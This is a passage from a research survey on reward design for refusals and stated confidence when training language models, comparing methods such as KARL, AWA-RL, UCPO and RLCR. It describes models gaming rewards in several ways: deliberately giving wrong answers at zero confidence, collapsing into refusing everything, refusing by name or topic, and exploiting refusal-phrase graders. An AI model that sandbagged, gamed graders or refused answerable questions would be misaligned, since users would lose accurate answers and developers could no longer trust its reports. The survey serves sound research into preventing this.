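| Llama 8B, NaturalQuestions | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 |
| Llama 8B, BioASQ | 55.8 / 0.3 / 43.9 | 39.0 / 57.0 / 4.0 | 57.7 / 32.8 / 9.5 |
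| Qwen 7B, NaturalQuestions | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 |
| Qwen 7B, BioASQ | 43.2 / 21.8 / 35.0 | 25.2 / 67.8 / 7.0 | 43.0 / 35.2 / 21.8 |

KARL keeps far more right answers than the ternary reward, but also more wrong ones. On NaturalQuestions, it gives the Llama model 7.8 more right answers and 5.2 more wrong ones per hundred questions, which is an improvement only if a wrong answer counts for less than 1.5 right ones. For the Qwen model on the same test set, the ternary reward does better even at λ = 1, scoring 6.8 to KARL's 2.1. On the other three test sets, KARL scores higher at λ = 1 for both models. Part of its advantage therefore comes from a more lenient threshold for answering.

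Both the binary reward and the KARL reward are needed in the first stage. With only the binary reward, the model stopped refusing altogether, and the second stage could not restore refusals because there were none to reinforce. With only the KARL reward, the Llama model refused 50.0% of the questions in NaturalQuestions and answered 36.0% correctly, fewer than it had answered correctly before training.

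The training questions must also be hard enough for the model to learn to refuse. When the model could already answer about 90% of them before training, it refused only 0.5% of the test questions afterward and got 51.0% wrong.

### TIAR: a small correction to the advantage

TIAR, the method from Pan and colleagues described earlier, keeps the ternary reward's threshold of 0.5 and adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of each refusal, where p is the share of attempted answers that are right.

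TIAR does not remove the pressure that Gao and colleagues identified. In a group of two refusals and six wrong answers, p is 0, so each refusal's advantage rises from +1.73 to +2.73. In a group of one right answer and seven refusals, p is 1, so each refusal's advantage falls from −0.38 to −1.38. TIAR therefore teaches the model to refuse faster on questions it always gets wrong, but discourages refusals more strongly on questions it can answer. Which effect is larger depends on the data.

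TIAR improved little on the plain ternary reward. The Llama model's average accuracy across the test sets was 72.6% with TIAR and 72.7% without it. With TIAR, the F1 score for refusals, which penalizes both missed and unnecessary refusals, fell from 78.9 to 77.6 on mathematics problems with missing information and rose from 58.0 to 58.2 on questions with false premises.

Pan and colleagues also tried the correction at 30% of its full strength. Accuracy on one set of questions about recent events was then 37%, compared with 54% with no correction and 55% at full strength. This uneven pattern in single runs suggests that chance differences between runs are larger than the gains.

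### AWA-RL: success rates measured in advance

Search agents, which look up documents over several steps before answering, have an additional incentive to refuse because refusing lets them skip the search. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B as a search agent on questions that require combining several facts. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0.

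With a fixed refusal reward of 0.05, the agent refused 99.9% of questions. Refusing had the higher expected reward only when the chance of answering correctly was below 5%, yet the same agent answered 49.3% of questions correctly when refusals received no reward. GRPO probably contributed because it divides by the standard deviation of rewards in each group. In a group of only wrong answers and refusals, this makes a reward of 0.05 count as much as a reward of 1.

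Their method, AWA-RL, first measures how often a separate version of the agent, trained without refusals, answers each question correctly. If this success rate is p, the refusal reward is

$$R_a = 1 - p^{\gamma} - P$$

The setting γ ranges from 0 to 1, and lower values make the agent refuse less. The term P corrects the overall refusal rate. When the agent refuses more than the success rates predict, P lowers the refusal reward, which falls to −1 if the agent refuses everything. When the agent refuses less than predicted, P raises the refusal reward.

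If P is zero and the agent's current chance of being right is p, answering has the higher expected reward when p > 1 − p^γ. The threshold for p is 0.5 at γ = 1 and 0.38 at γ = 0.5. Zhang and colleagues preferred γ = 0.2, which puts the threshold at about 0.25.

The table gives average percentages over three test sets. In the lower rows, the agent first learned to search from 5,000 examples that a stronger model generated.

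| Starting point | Refusal reward | Right | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search examples | Fixed at 0 | 49.3 | 1.7 | 49.0 |
| | Fixed at 0.05 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 45.9 | 24.6 | 29.5 |
| After search examples | Fixed at 0 | 55.2 | 1.2 | 43.6 |
| | Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 23.9 | 27.3 |
| | Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6 | 44.1 | 13.3 |
| | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 19.2 | 27.9 |

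AWA-RL prevents the collapse when the search examples are left out. Even a fixed reward of 0.8 causes no collapse when they are included, so the starting model seems to matter at least as much as the reward. AWA-RL still does better than a fixed reward of 0.2, with about the same share of wrong answers and four more right answers per hundred questions.

The correction P must act before the model refuses everything. If every response in a group is a refusal, they all earn the same reward, so their advantages are zero even when that reward is −1.

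### UCPO: separate comparisons for answers and refusals

*UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same collapse in mathematics. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B answered about 19% of the test problems correctly. When it was trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed value of 0.5 or more for a refusal, its refusal rate rose to 100%.

UCPO compares right and wrong answers only with each other, so refusals cannot change their advantages. A refusal's advantage is then the advantage of a right answer multiplied by

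$$g = \frac{P_w}{P_u + P_w}\,(1 - P_u) \;-\; \frac{P_r}{P_r + P_w}\,P_u$$

Here $P_r$, $P_w$ and $P_u$ are the shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals in the group. Many wrong answers raise g, while many refusals lower it.

This formula sets no answer threshold. Training makes refusals more likely when g is positive and less likely when it is negative, which pushes the refusal rate for each question toward the value where g is zero. That rate is about 22% when nine in ten answers are right, 44% when half are right and 72% when one in ten is right. A model with exactly these rates would refuse some questions it nearly always gets right and answer some it nearly always gets wrong. In practice, Zeng and colleagues average g with its mean over the batch, so the rates for individual questions will differ somewhat.

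UCPO also discards every group that doesn't contain both a right and a wrong answer. This removes the groups with only wrong answers and refusals, which Gao and colleagues blame for collapse. But a question the model never gets right then produces no update, so the model has to learn to refuse it from other questions. KARL, by contrast, rewards refusals only in groups with no right answer.

On mathematics, UCPO raised the share of the Llama model's answers that were right from 19.1% to 28.5%, and the model refused 39% of problems. Qwen3-8B's share rose from 75.5% to 79.6%. On multiple-choice questions, the Llama model's share rose from 43.9% to 58.6%, but it refused 47% of them. On the same questions, an F1 score that penalises wrong answers and excessive refusals fell from 43.9 to 43.1, while ordinary binary training raised it to 49.3. UCPO's main benefit therefore appears on problems hard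 enough for a fixed reward to cause collapse.

### When the model influences its own refusal reward

KARL, TIAR and UCPO all estimate difficulty from the responses of the model they are training, so the model's behaviour affects how much a refusal earns. KARL treats a question as beyond the model's knowledge when no response in the group is correct, so a model that refuses every question earns +1 each time, as much as one that answers every question correctly.

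GRPO only compares responses within a group, so this high total does not by itself push the model towards refusing. The threshold does move, though. If a share a of the other seven responses attempt an answer, refusing has the higher expected reward when (1 − aq)⁷ > q:

| Share of other responses that attempt an answer | Refusing pays when q is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.31 |
| 10% | 0.63 |

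Suppose the model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. Answering earns more when most of the other responses are attempts, but refusing earns more when only a tenth are. So the more the model refuses, the more it gains by refusing again. KARL's first stage counters this with a binary reward that never gives a refusal a positive advantage.

Wrong answers can have a similar effect. All three methods reinforce refusals more when the success rate is lower, so a model that became less accurate would learn to refuse more. GRPO does not directly reward a wrong answer for strengthening refusals, because each response has its own advantage and a wrong answer's advantage is still negative. The effect would have to come through parameters that influence both accuracy and refusals, and it is unclear how often that happens.

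AWA-RL avoids this problem by measuring success rates on a separate model before training. These estimates go out of date as the agent learns, so a question it has learned to answer still has a high refusal reward. The correction P uses the agent's current behaviour but depends only on how many questions it refuses, so the agent could match the expected number while refusing the wrong questions.

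## How should rewards for stated confidence be shaped so that a wrong answer never pays?

The average reward should be highest when a model states a confidence equal to its chance of being right, and it should always increase with that chance. Several well-known scoring rules meet only the first requirement, so a model facing a hard question can earn more by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence than by trying. One simple reward that meets both gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between that score and the stated confidence.

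### Tiers of confidence

A ternary reward treats "1934" and "perhaps 1934, but I am unsure" alike. Developers can separate them by giving hedged answers their own rewards, as in this example:

| Response | If right | If wrong | Expected reward | At q = 0.3 | At q = 0.6 | At q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answer | +1 | −2 | 3q − 2 | −1.1 | −0.2 | +0.7 |
| Hedged answer | +0.5 | −0.5 | q − 0.5 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
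| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three expected rewards are straight lines when plotted against q. The refusal line is flat at 0. The hedging line crosses it at q = 0.5, and the steeper confident-answer line crosses the hedging line at q = 0.75. A model therefore gets the highest expected reward by refusing below 0.5, hedging between 0.5 and 0.75, and answering confidently above 0.75.

It is easy to make the penalty for a hedged wrong answer too small. The next table changes only that reward:

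| Hedged wrong answer | Hedging earns most when q is between |
|---|---|
| −1 | No range: all three lines cross at 0.67 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 and 0.75 |
| −0.1 | 0.17 and 0.79 |
| 0 | 0 and 0.80 |

If a hedged wrong answer earns −0.1, the model should hedge on nearly everything except the questions it almost certainly knows and those it has little chance of getting right. Readers then learn very little from a hedge, because the answer could have a 20% or a 75% chance of being right. If a hedged wrong answer earns 0, refusing never earns more than hedging, so the model can put "perhaps" in front of an invented birthplace without losing any reward.

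### Confidence as a number

Tiers also require the grader to decide which wordings count as hedges. A model can avoid this by stating its confidence as a number c between 0 and 1. The developer then chooses a reward f(c) for right answers and g(c) for wrong ones, and the expected reward is

$$q\,f(c) + (1-q)\,g(c)$$

Many choices of f and g reward the model for misstating its confidence. If a right answer earns c and a wrong one loses c, the expected reward is c(2q − 1). The model then earns most by stating full confidence whenever q is above 0.5 and zero confidence whenever it is below.

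A proper scoring rule is a pair of rewards, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, whose expected value is always highest when c equals q. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. It subtracts (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. The slope of the expected reward with respect to c is 2(q − c), so the expected reward rises until c reaches q and then falls.

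The Brier score alone gives a model no incentive to answer correctly. A model that is right with probability q and honestly reports that confidence receives an average penalty of q(1 − q), which is 0.21 at q = 0.3. A model that deliberately answers wrongly and states zero confidence receives no penalty. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with only this score on four datasets ended up answering almost no questions correctly on any of them.

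Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the missing incentive. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), combines the ordinary correctness reward with the Brier score:

$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer stated with 80% confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong one loses 0.64. A model whose stated confidence q matches its accuracy earns q − q(1 − q) = q² on average. Since q² rises with q, the model cannot gain by making itself less accurate.

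### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. They used 20,000 HotpotQA questions and, for each one, removed zero, one or both of the paragraphs that held the answer. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then analyzed what might be wrong with them, then gave its confidence as a number.

The table compares this model with the untrained model, a model trained on a binary reward, and the binary-reward model paired with a second model of the same size that predicts whether the first model's answers are right. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, with answers sorted into ten groups by confidence.

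| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other sets | Calibration error, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward and second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR lost about one point of accuracy and removed nearly all of the calibration error. On subjects outside the training data, its calibration error was 0.21, which is half that of binary training but still large. The second model did almost as well, but using it doubles the number of large models to train and run.

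Training on mathematics gave a similar result. The model trained with RLCR solved 72.7% of problems, compared with 72.9% for the binary reward, and its calibration error was 0.10 instead of 0.26. In a variant, Damani and colleagues first showed the model 500 examples of careful uncertainty analysis. This lowered the calibration error outside mathematics from 0.25 to 0.18, but also lowered accuracy there from 50.9% to 43.8%.

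Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Adding an analysis to the binary-reward model lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

A model can have a low calibration error even if its stated confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that was right 62% of the time and stated 62% confidence on every question would have a calibration error of zero. Its average squared error would be about 0.235, and RLCR's on HotpotQA was only a little better, at 0.21. Given one right and one wrong answer, the RLCR model stated higher confidence in the right one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a model that stated confidence at random. This suggests that the RLCR model had learned to match its confidence to its overall accuracy,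 but had made only modest progress in distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

### Answering wrongly on purpose

RLCR works because the correctness reward is large enough to outweigh the Brier penalty. Doubling the penalty breaks it. Tan and colleagues call this version Brier-2 and the original Brier-1. For a question with q = 0.3:

| | Honest attempt, c = 0.3: if right | Honest attempt: if wrong | Honest attempt: average | Deliberate error, c = 0 |
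|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier-1 | +0.51 | −0.09 | +0.09 | 0 |
| Brier-2 | +0.02 | −0.18 | −0.12 | 0 |

Under Brier-2, the honest attempt loses 0.12 on average, so the model scores higher by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating, accurately, that it has zero confidence in it. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. The average reward for an honest attempt is q(2q − 1), so a deliberate error scores higher on every question the model would get right less than half the time.

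The logarithmic score, another standard proper scoring rule, has the same problem. It adds ln(c) if the answer is right and ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. Tan and colleagues' Log-1 scheme adds a bonus of 1 for a right answer. Under this scheme, an honest attempt at q = 0.3 loses 0.31 on average, and deliberate errors score better than honest attempts up to q = 0.65. A larger bonus shrinks this range but cannot remove it. Damani and colleagues prove that the penalty for being right at very low stated confidence grows without limit, so any fixed bonus is too small for some questions.

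Tan and colleagues tested whether models find this loophole. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random, again without GRPO's division, and drew 16 responses to each test question. The table shows the share of right answers by difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.627 | 0.425 | 0.210 |
| Brier-1 | 0.632 | 0.418 | 0.203 |
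| Brier-2 | 0.530 | 0.232 | 0.096 |
| Log-1 | 0.202 | 0.062 | 0.020 |

Brier-1 removed almost no right answers. Brier-2 removed 16% of the right answers on easy questions and 54% on hard ones, as the theory predicts, because trying to answer hard questions loses reward. Log-1, which has a higher break-even point, removed more right answers at every difficulty level.

The size of the effect varied greatly between datasets. On BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, accuracy with Brier-2 stayed within half a point of accuracy with the correctness-only reward at every difficulty level, including hard problems the model solved only 32% of the time. On DeepMath-103K, another mathematics set, both Brier-2 and Log-1 reduced accuracy to almost zero, although the correctness-only model solved between 39% and 53% of the problems.

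Tan and colleagues leave the reason for future work, but the condition behind refusal collapse may explain part of it. If honest attempts lose reward on average, a model that cannot tell which problems it can solve gets the most reward by giving up on all of them. Accuracy on DeepMath-103K was close to or below Brier-2's break-even point of 0.5 at every level, while accuracy on BigMath was far above it at two of the three levels.

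The models that gave up sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A reader would accept that, and it is what a developer wants when the model cannot answer the question. But the grader counts "Unknown" as a wrong answer, so an invented date with a confidence of 0 gets the same reward. Giving up also stops the model from learning to answer questions it could have mastered with practice. Tan and colleagues point out that a developer may miss this if accuracy on the remaining questions rises enough to lift the average.

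### Conditions that rule out deliberate errors

Tan and colleagues work out which smooth pairs of rewards leave no incentive for deliberate errors. There are three conditions:

1. At every confidence c, the slopes of the two rewards balance: c f′(c) + (1 − c) g′(c) = 0. A model whose chance of being right is c then gains nothing by shading its stated confidence up or down.
2. As c rises, f(c) never falls and g(c) never rises.
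3. At a stated confidence close to zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The third condition separates Brier-1 from Brier-2. At c = 0, a right answer earns 0 under Brier-1, the same as a wrong one. Under Brier-2, the right answer earns −1, so a model that expects to state zero confidence gets a higher reward by answering wrongly.

Only the low end of the confidence scale needs checking. An honest model's average reward changes with q at a rate of f(q) − g(q), the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. By the second condition, this gap never decreases as confidence rises. If it is zero or above at the low end, accuracy never lowers the reward anywhere on the scale.

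These conditions still permit the plain binary reward, in which f is always 1 and g is always 0. That reward favors accuracy but is the same for any stated confidence. To make stating the true confidence strictly better than stating any other number, f must rise and g must fall over the whole range of confidence.

The conditions also suggest how to fix the logarithmic score. Tan and colleagues reduced its weight to 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, and set the minimum stated confidence at 1/202. A right answer at that minimum then received 0 and a wrong one slightly less. Accuracy on their modified HotpotQA returned to 0.627, 0.420 and 0.209, almost the same as the correctness-only figures.

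### One reward from many thresholds

Wu and colleagues arrived at the same reward as RLCR by a different route. After Explicit Risk Thresholding failed, they removed the threshold from the prompt and had the model answer and state its confidence. To score a response, imagine a threshold t. If c is at least t, the response counts as an answer and earns +1 or −1. If c is lower, it counts as a refusal and earns 2t − 1, which puts the answer threshold at t. The final reward is the average of these scores over every t from 0 to 1:

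$$\text{Right: } \int_0^c 1\,dt + \int_c^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2c - c^2$$

$$\text{Wrong: } \int_0^c (-1)\,dt + \int_c^1 (2t-1)\,dt = -c^2$$

Since 2c − c² equals 1 − (1 − c)², this is Brier-1. The derivation also helps explain why a deliberate error cannot earn more expected reward than an honest attempt. At each threshold t, a model maximizes its expected reward if its response counts as an answer when q is above t and as a refusal when q is below t. Stating c = q achieves this at every threshold. A deliberate error stated with zero confidence counts as a refusal at every threshold, so the model forgoes the expected reward from an honest attempt at thresholds below q.

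The tiered example is an average of this kind with only two thresholds. It adds half of a ternary reward with λ = 1 to half of one with λ = 3. A hedged response counts as an answer only under the first, so it earns +0.5 or −0.5. A confident response counts under both, so it earns +1 or −2. Weakening the penalty for hedged errors to −0.1 moves the two thresholds to 0.17 and 0.79.

Developers can give some thresholds more weight than others. Tan and colleagues prove that every smooth scheme that meets their three conditions is a weighted sum of ternary rewards, plus constants that favour right answers or treat both outcomes alike. The weights determine which errors in stated confidence reduce the expected reward most. If a model's chance of being right, q, is 0.7, then under Brier-1 stating either 0.9 or 0.5 lowers its expected reward by 0.04 compared with stating 0.7. If the ternary rewards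 from λ = 0 upwards are instead weighted equally across the thresholds, the reward for a right answer, f(c), becomes c and the reward for a wrong one, g(c), becomes c + ln(1 − c). Stating 0.9 then lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while stating 0.5 lowers it by only 0.05. Models that Tan and colleagues trained with this second scheme were generally less overconfident than those trained on correctness alone.

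Strong protection against overconfidence can reduce accuracy. On DeepMath-103K, the second scheme lowered accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points, although it meets all three conditions. On the other datasets the loss was at most 2.5 points. One possible cause is that the scheme gives little reward for accuracy on hard questions. An honest attempt at q = 0.3 receives an average reward of 0.05, compared with 0.09 under Brier-1 and 0.3 under the binary reward. The conditions guarantee that accuracy is always rewarded, but the reward may be too small to guide training.

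### Getting refusals back

None of these rewards specifies when the model should refuse to answer. A response with 5% confidence still contains an answer, so a developer who wants the model to say "I don't know" has to add that behavior separately.

Tan and colleagues suggest subtracting f(t) from the reward for every right answer and g(t) from the reward for every wrong one, so that accuracy increases the reward only above a threshold t, but this does not produce a usable threshold. With Brier-1 and t = 0.5, the shift lowers the reward for right answers by 0.75 and raises it for wrong ones by 0.25, which gives the plain Brier score plus 0.25. An honest attempt at q = 0.8 then has an expected reward of 0.09, while a deliberate error at zero confidence gets 0.25. Small improvements in accuracy do increase the reward above 0.5, as their theorem states, but the deliberate error gets a higher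 reward at every q below 1. Their models stopped answering correctly under this reward.

A separate reward for refusing avoids the problem. Under Brier-1, an honest attempt earns q² on average, so a refusal reward of t² is higher exactly when q is below t. For a threshold of 0.5, a refusal would earn 0.25, while a deliberate error at zero confidence would earn 0. But refusing then becomes an action during training again, which risks refusal collapse.

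Che and colleagues propose keeping refusals out of training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence. After training, the developer chooses λ, and the system shows an answer only if the reported confidence is above λ/(1+λ). Otherwise, it shows a refusal. The developer can change the threshold without further training.

They recommend a larger correctness reward than RLCR's. If a right answer earns a bonus of α, the reward is αy − (c − y)², and an honest attempt averages q(q − 1 + α):

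| α | Right answer at c = 0 | Honest attempt at q = 0.3 | A deliberate error pays when q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Brier score alone) | −1 | −0.21 | 1 |
| 0.5 (Brier-2 at half size) | −0.5 | −0.06 | 0.5 |
| 1 (RLCR) | 0 | +0.09 | Never |
| 2 (Che and colleagues) | +1 | +0.39 | Never |

At α = 1 the reward gives no incentive to be wrong, but at zero confidence it is the same for right and wrong answers. Suppose a model has so far failed a question every time and has learned to state zero confidence on it. If one of its sampled responses is then correct, that response earns 0, as the wrong ones do, so training does not reinforce it. Any α above 1 gives the correct response a higher reward. RLCR's nearly unchanged accuracy suggests that this problem did little harm in practice, perhaps because models rarely state a confidence of exactly zero.

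In the simulations that had ended in refusal collapse at λ = 4.5, having the model report its confidence brought the result close to the best possible. With the strongest signal of difficulty, the model answered 44% of questions, compared with an ideal of 47%, and earned 97% of the available reward.

Che and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with α = 2 on the mix of easy and hard factual questions that had made the same model refuse everything under an error penalty. For a group of questions that the model got right more than 90% of the time, its reported confidence was initially high enough to show only 47% of its answers. After training, this share, called coverage, was between 78% and 81% in three runs. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average squared error of the confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage, 94% accuracy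 and a squared error of 0.05.

The method clearly avoids collapse, but these figures are weaker evidence that the reports pick out wrong answers. If the smaller model's accuracy and squared error come from the same questions, reporting 0.69 every time would have produced an error of about 0.21, slightly lower than that of the trained reports. A developer also needs coverage to be low on questions the model gets wrong, and high coverage on easy questions cannot show that it is.

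Che and colleagues did not test the part of the proposal that matters most to users, which is confidence that the model writes down. They instead read confidence from the model's internal state with a linear probe, a small trained formula that turns the state into a number. They applied the probe after the question and before the answer, so it could not use anything the model worked out while answering. A written number might behave differently, and whether such numbers reflect knowledge at all is a separate question.

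The experiments of Wu and colleagues are closer to what a user would see. Their models can state a confidence in writing, and the system withholds the answer if that number is below the user's threshold. They also tried taking the confidence from PPO's value network, which estimates the expected reward, and found this a strong alternative. They measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improved over answering everything, averaged across all thresholds. On BeyondAIME, a set of difficult mathematics problems, their 4-billion-parameter model gained 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. If the logarithms are natural, the ratio rose about 2.2-fold for their model and 1.2-fold for GPT-5. The measure compares each model with itself, so these gains don't show that the smaller model gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5.

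The same model, trained only on mathematics, had about the same calibration error on SimpleQA as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. This is encouraging evidence that calibration carries over to new subjects, but a model that is nearly always wrong can score well on calibration by stating low confidence every time.

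## How else can a model earn the reward without becoming more honest?

A model can also raise its reward by exploiting weaknesses in the grader or the training questions. For example, it may learn to refuse whenever a name looks unfamiliar, or to word its guesses so that the grader counts them as refusals. Refusals are especially easy to exploit because a grader can recognise the words "I don't know" but cannot check whether the model lacked the answer. Bottman and Oblomkov group "I don't know" with other verdicts that earn a reward without any check, such as a model's claim that a program has no bugs.

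### Three faults with one name

Researchers often use "reward hacking" for three faults that need different repairs:

- **Optimiser fault:** The intended behaviour would earn the most reward, but training does not reach it. Refusal collapse can happen this way.
- **Reward fault:** The rewards favour the wrong behaviour even if the grader makes no mistakes, as with the scoring rules that make deliberate wrong answers profitable.
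- **Grader or data fault:** The rewards are sound, but the grader misjudges some responses, or a cruder rule earns nearly as much as the intended one on the training questions.

A developer can tell whether the problem lies in the optimiser, the reward, the grader or the training data by writing out the intended responses to some training questions and scoring them with the training reward. If they score higher than the trained model's responses, the problem is the optimiser. If they score lower, someone can correct the grader's mistakes by hand and compare the scores again. The problem is the reward if the intended responses still score lower, and the grader if they no longer do. If the model has learned a shortcut from the data, its responses score about as well as the intended ones on the training questions but much worse on different questions.

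Training curves alone cannot show whether the grader has been rewarding wrong answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, consider a grader that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. The training record holds the prompts, the responses, the grader's verdicts and anything computed from them. It would look the same whether or not some accepted answers were wrong, so a monitor that reads only this record flags a problem equally often in both cases. Their proof uses rewards of 0 and 1, but the reasoning does not depend on the number of reward bands. A curve can give reason to suspect that wrong answers were accepted, but confirming it takes information from outside training.

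### Refusing by topic, name or style

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on a fifth of the questions about people with rare names, and a 10% chance on the rest. At λ = 1, answering all of them earns an average reward of −0.48, refusing all of them earns 0, and refusing only the ones with a 10% chance earns +0.16. The crude rule "refuse rare names" therefore achieves three quarters of the possible gain. The training curves also look good, because reward and accuracy on answered questions both rise as the model answers fewer questions.

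This is a conjecture for ternary rewards. The nearest evidence comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, an informal study in which the independent researcher kalomaze asked Qwen3-8B about invented researchers and well-known real ones. Kalomaze trained a small scoring layer on a frozen copy of the model to separate preferred responses from rejected ones, rather than checking answers. For an invented researcher, the preferred response expressed doubt that the person existed. For a real one, the preferred response gave a substantive answer, and the rejected response falsely denied knowledge. The layer ranked the preferred response higher in every pair.

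In the first attempts, there were unequal numbers of questions about real people and invented researchers, and the reward was the layer's raw score, with no upper limit. The model increasingly denied knowing real people. kalomaze then balanced the questions and rewarded responses for matching the spread of scores among the preferred examples, rather than for scoring as high as possible. Over about 300 updates, the model learned to question the invented researchers while still answering questions about the real ones.

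A ternary reward already limits what a model can gain by refusing, because every refusal earns 0, however emphatic. Unbalanced questions remain a risk, but kalomaze changed the reward limit and the question balance together, so the study does not show which one mattered. The study also chose its real people by Wikipedia page views, so the final model may have learned to express doubt about anyone who is not famous. Only questions about obscure real people would reveal that.

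Bottman and Oblomkov saw a similar spillover with code. Their models earned a reward for reporting a bug with a working example, and a smaller but certain reward for calling a program correct. When bug reports on faulty programs had three times the expected reward, two models called correct programs correct only 45% and 52% of the time, although a bug report on those programs earned nothing.

The main countermeasure is to pair each unanswerable question with an answerable one that differs only in the detail that determines whether it can be answered. Bottman and Oblomkov did this in their logic problems by changing one condition in one rule so that the conclusion no longer followed. The number of facts, the number of rules and the length stayed the same, so a model couldn't use them to tell which questions were unanswerable.

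Ordinary questions are harder to pair. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) built test sets by having language models add flaws to answerable questions and their source passages. The mildest flaws left the question answerable. Although several models all had to approve each item, an expert rejected about 7% of a sample from one set and 12% from the other. Training on such errors would reward the model for refusing sound questions. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the necessary refusals on the first set but refused over 60% of the answerable questions. A model that reacted to any sign of a flaw, without judging whether it mattered, would behave the same way.

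Pairs of this kind do not cover sound questions like the one about the stranger's birthday. For those, a developer has to match people the model can correctly answer questions about with similarly famous people it can't, which again requires labels based on many sampled answers.

### Refusing ambiguous cases

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied models that answer questions about images. Their refusals concern harmful requests, so the study is only a parallel. The simplest reward depended mainly on a risk label and on whether the response contained a refusal phrase:

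| Request | Refusal | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3 | −3 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 |

Refusing every request would earn an average reward of +0.12 on the training data's mix of risky and harmless requests, and +0.72 with ambiguous requests added. (Both figures leave out small terms for length and repetition.) When ambiguous requests were added, the share of the 2-billion-parameter model's responses that a much larger model judged to be reward hacking, such as needless refusals, rose from 42.6% to 48.1%. The test set also gained ambiguous requests, which may account for some of the rise.

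The fault lies in the reward, because the table itself favours refusing ambiguous requests. The same fault would arise for factual questions if a label-based reward marked half-known questions as unanswerable. Yao and colleagues reduced the problem by lowering the reward for refusing ambiguous requests to −0.2 and giving credit for words shared with a reference answer. The hacking rate fell to 25.5% without ambiguous requests and 30.6% with them. This fix requires a reference answer for every request.

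Yao and colleagues also gave credit for mentioning objects in the image, which a program checked by matching keywords. A response could earn this credit by listing objects without using them, and hacking rose slightly at all four model sizes. On a chart-reading task, they had a large vision model check the claims instead, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. The two graders were used on different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

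### Fixed phrases and missing answers

Programs often recognise refusals by searching for set phrases. The list that Yao and colleagues used includes "unable to", so the wrong answer "The builders were unable to open the bridge until 1934" would count as a refusal and earn 0 instead of −λ under a ternary reward. A refusal in unlisted words could receive the penalty for a wrong answer, so training would narrow the model's refusals to the listed phrases. Signs of these problems would be refusals that become nearly identical, or a measured refusal rate that differs from a human reader's count.

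Yao and colleagues also ran a stress test that gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for near matches and −1 for anything else. Between 45% and 68% of responses counted as hacking, depending on the algorithm and model size. Models can evidently find a rewarded phrase, but in this test the phrase was the highest-scoring response to every question, whereas a ternary reward gives more for a right answer than for a refusal.

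A stricter parser accepts a refusal only if the answer field contains the agreed phrase and nothing else, but it marks a sensible refusal in other words as an error. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) matches the literal word "Abstain" in training but uses GPT-4o to identify refusals in testing, because other models phrase refusals differently. On 100 mathematics examples, GPT-4o agreed with human labels 92% of the time for the untrained model and 97% for the trained one.

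*Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards both the refusal and the clarification that a model gives after it. The grader used in training accepted few bad clarifications but, on one test set, rejected many that the stronger o4-mini accepted. Rewards became so rare that the model needed supervised examples before reinforcement learning. A question like the birthday one also has nothing to clarify.

Some graders treat a response with no readable answer as a refusal, which can hide a large drop in accuracy. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length, none of which depended on the answer. Readable answers fell from 90.0% of responses to 10.9%, and accuracy from 50.0% to 7.2%. A ternary score with λ = 1 and 0 for a missing answer would have fallen only from +0.10 to about +0.03, because most of the wrong answers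 disappeared too.

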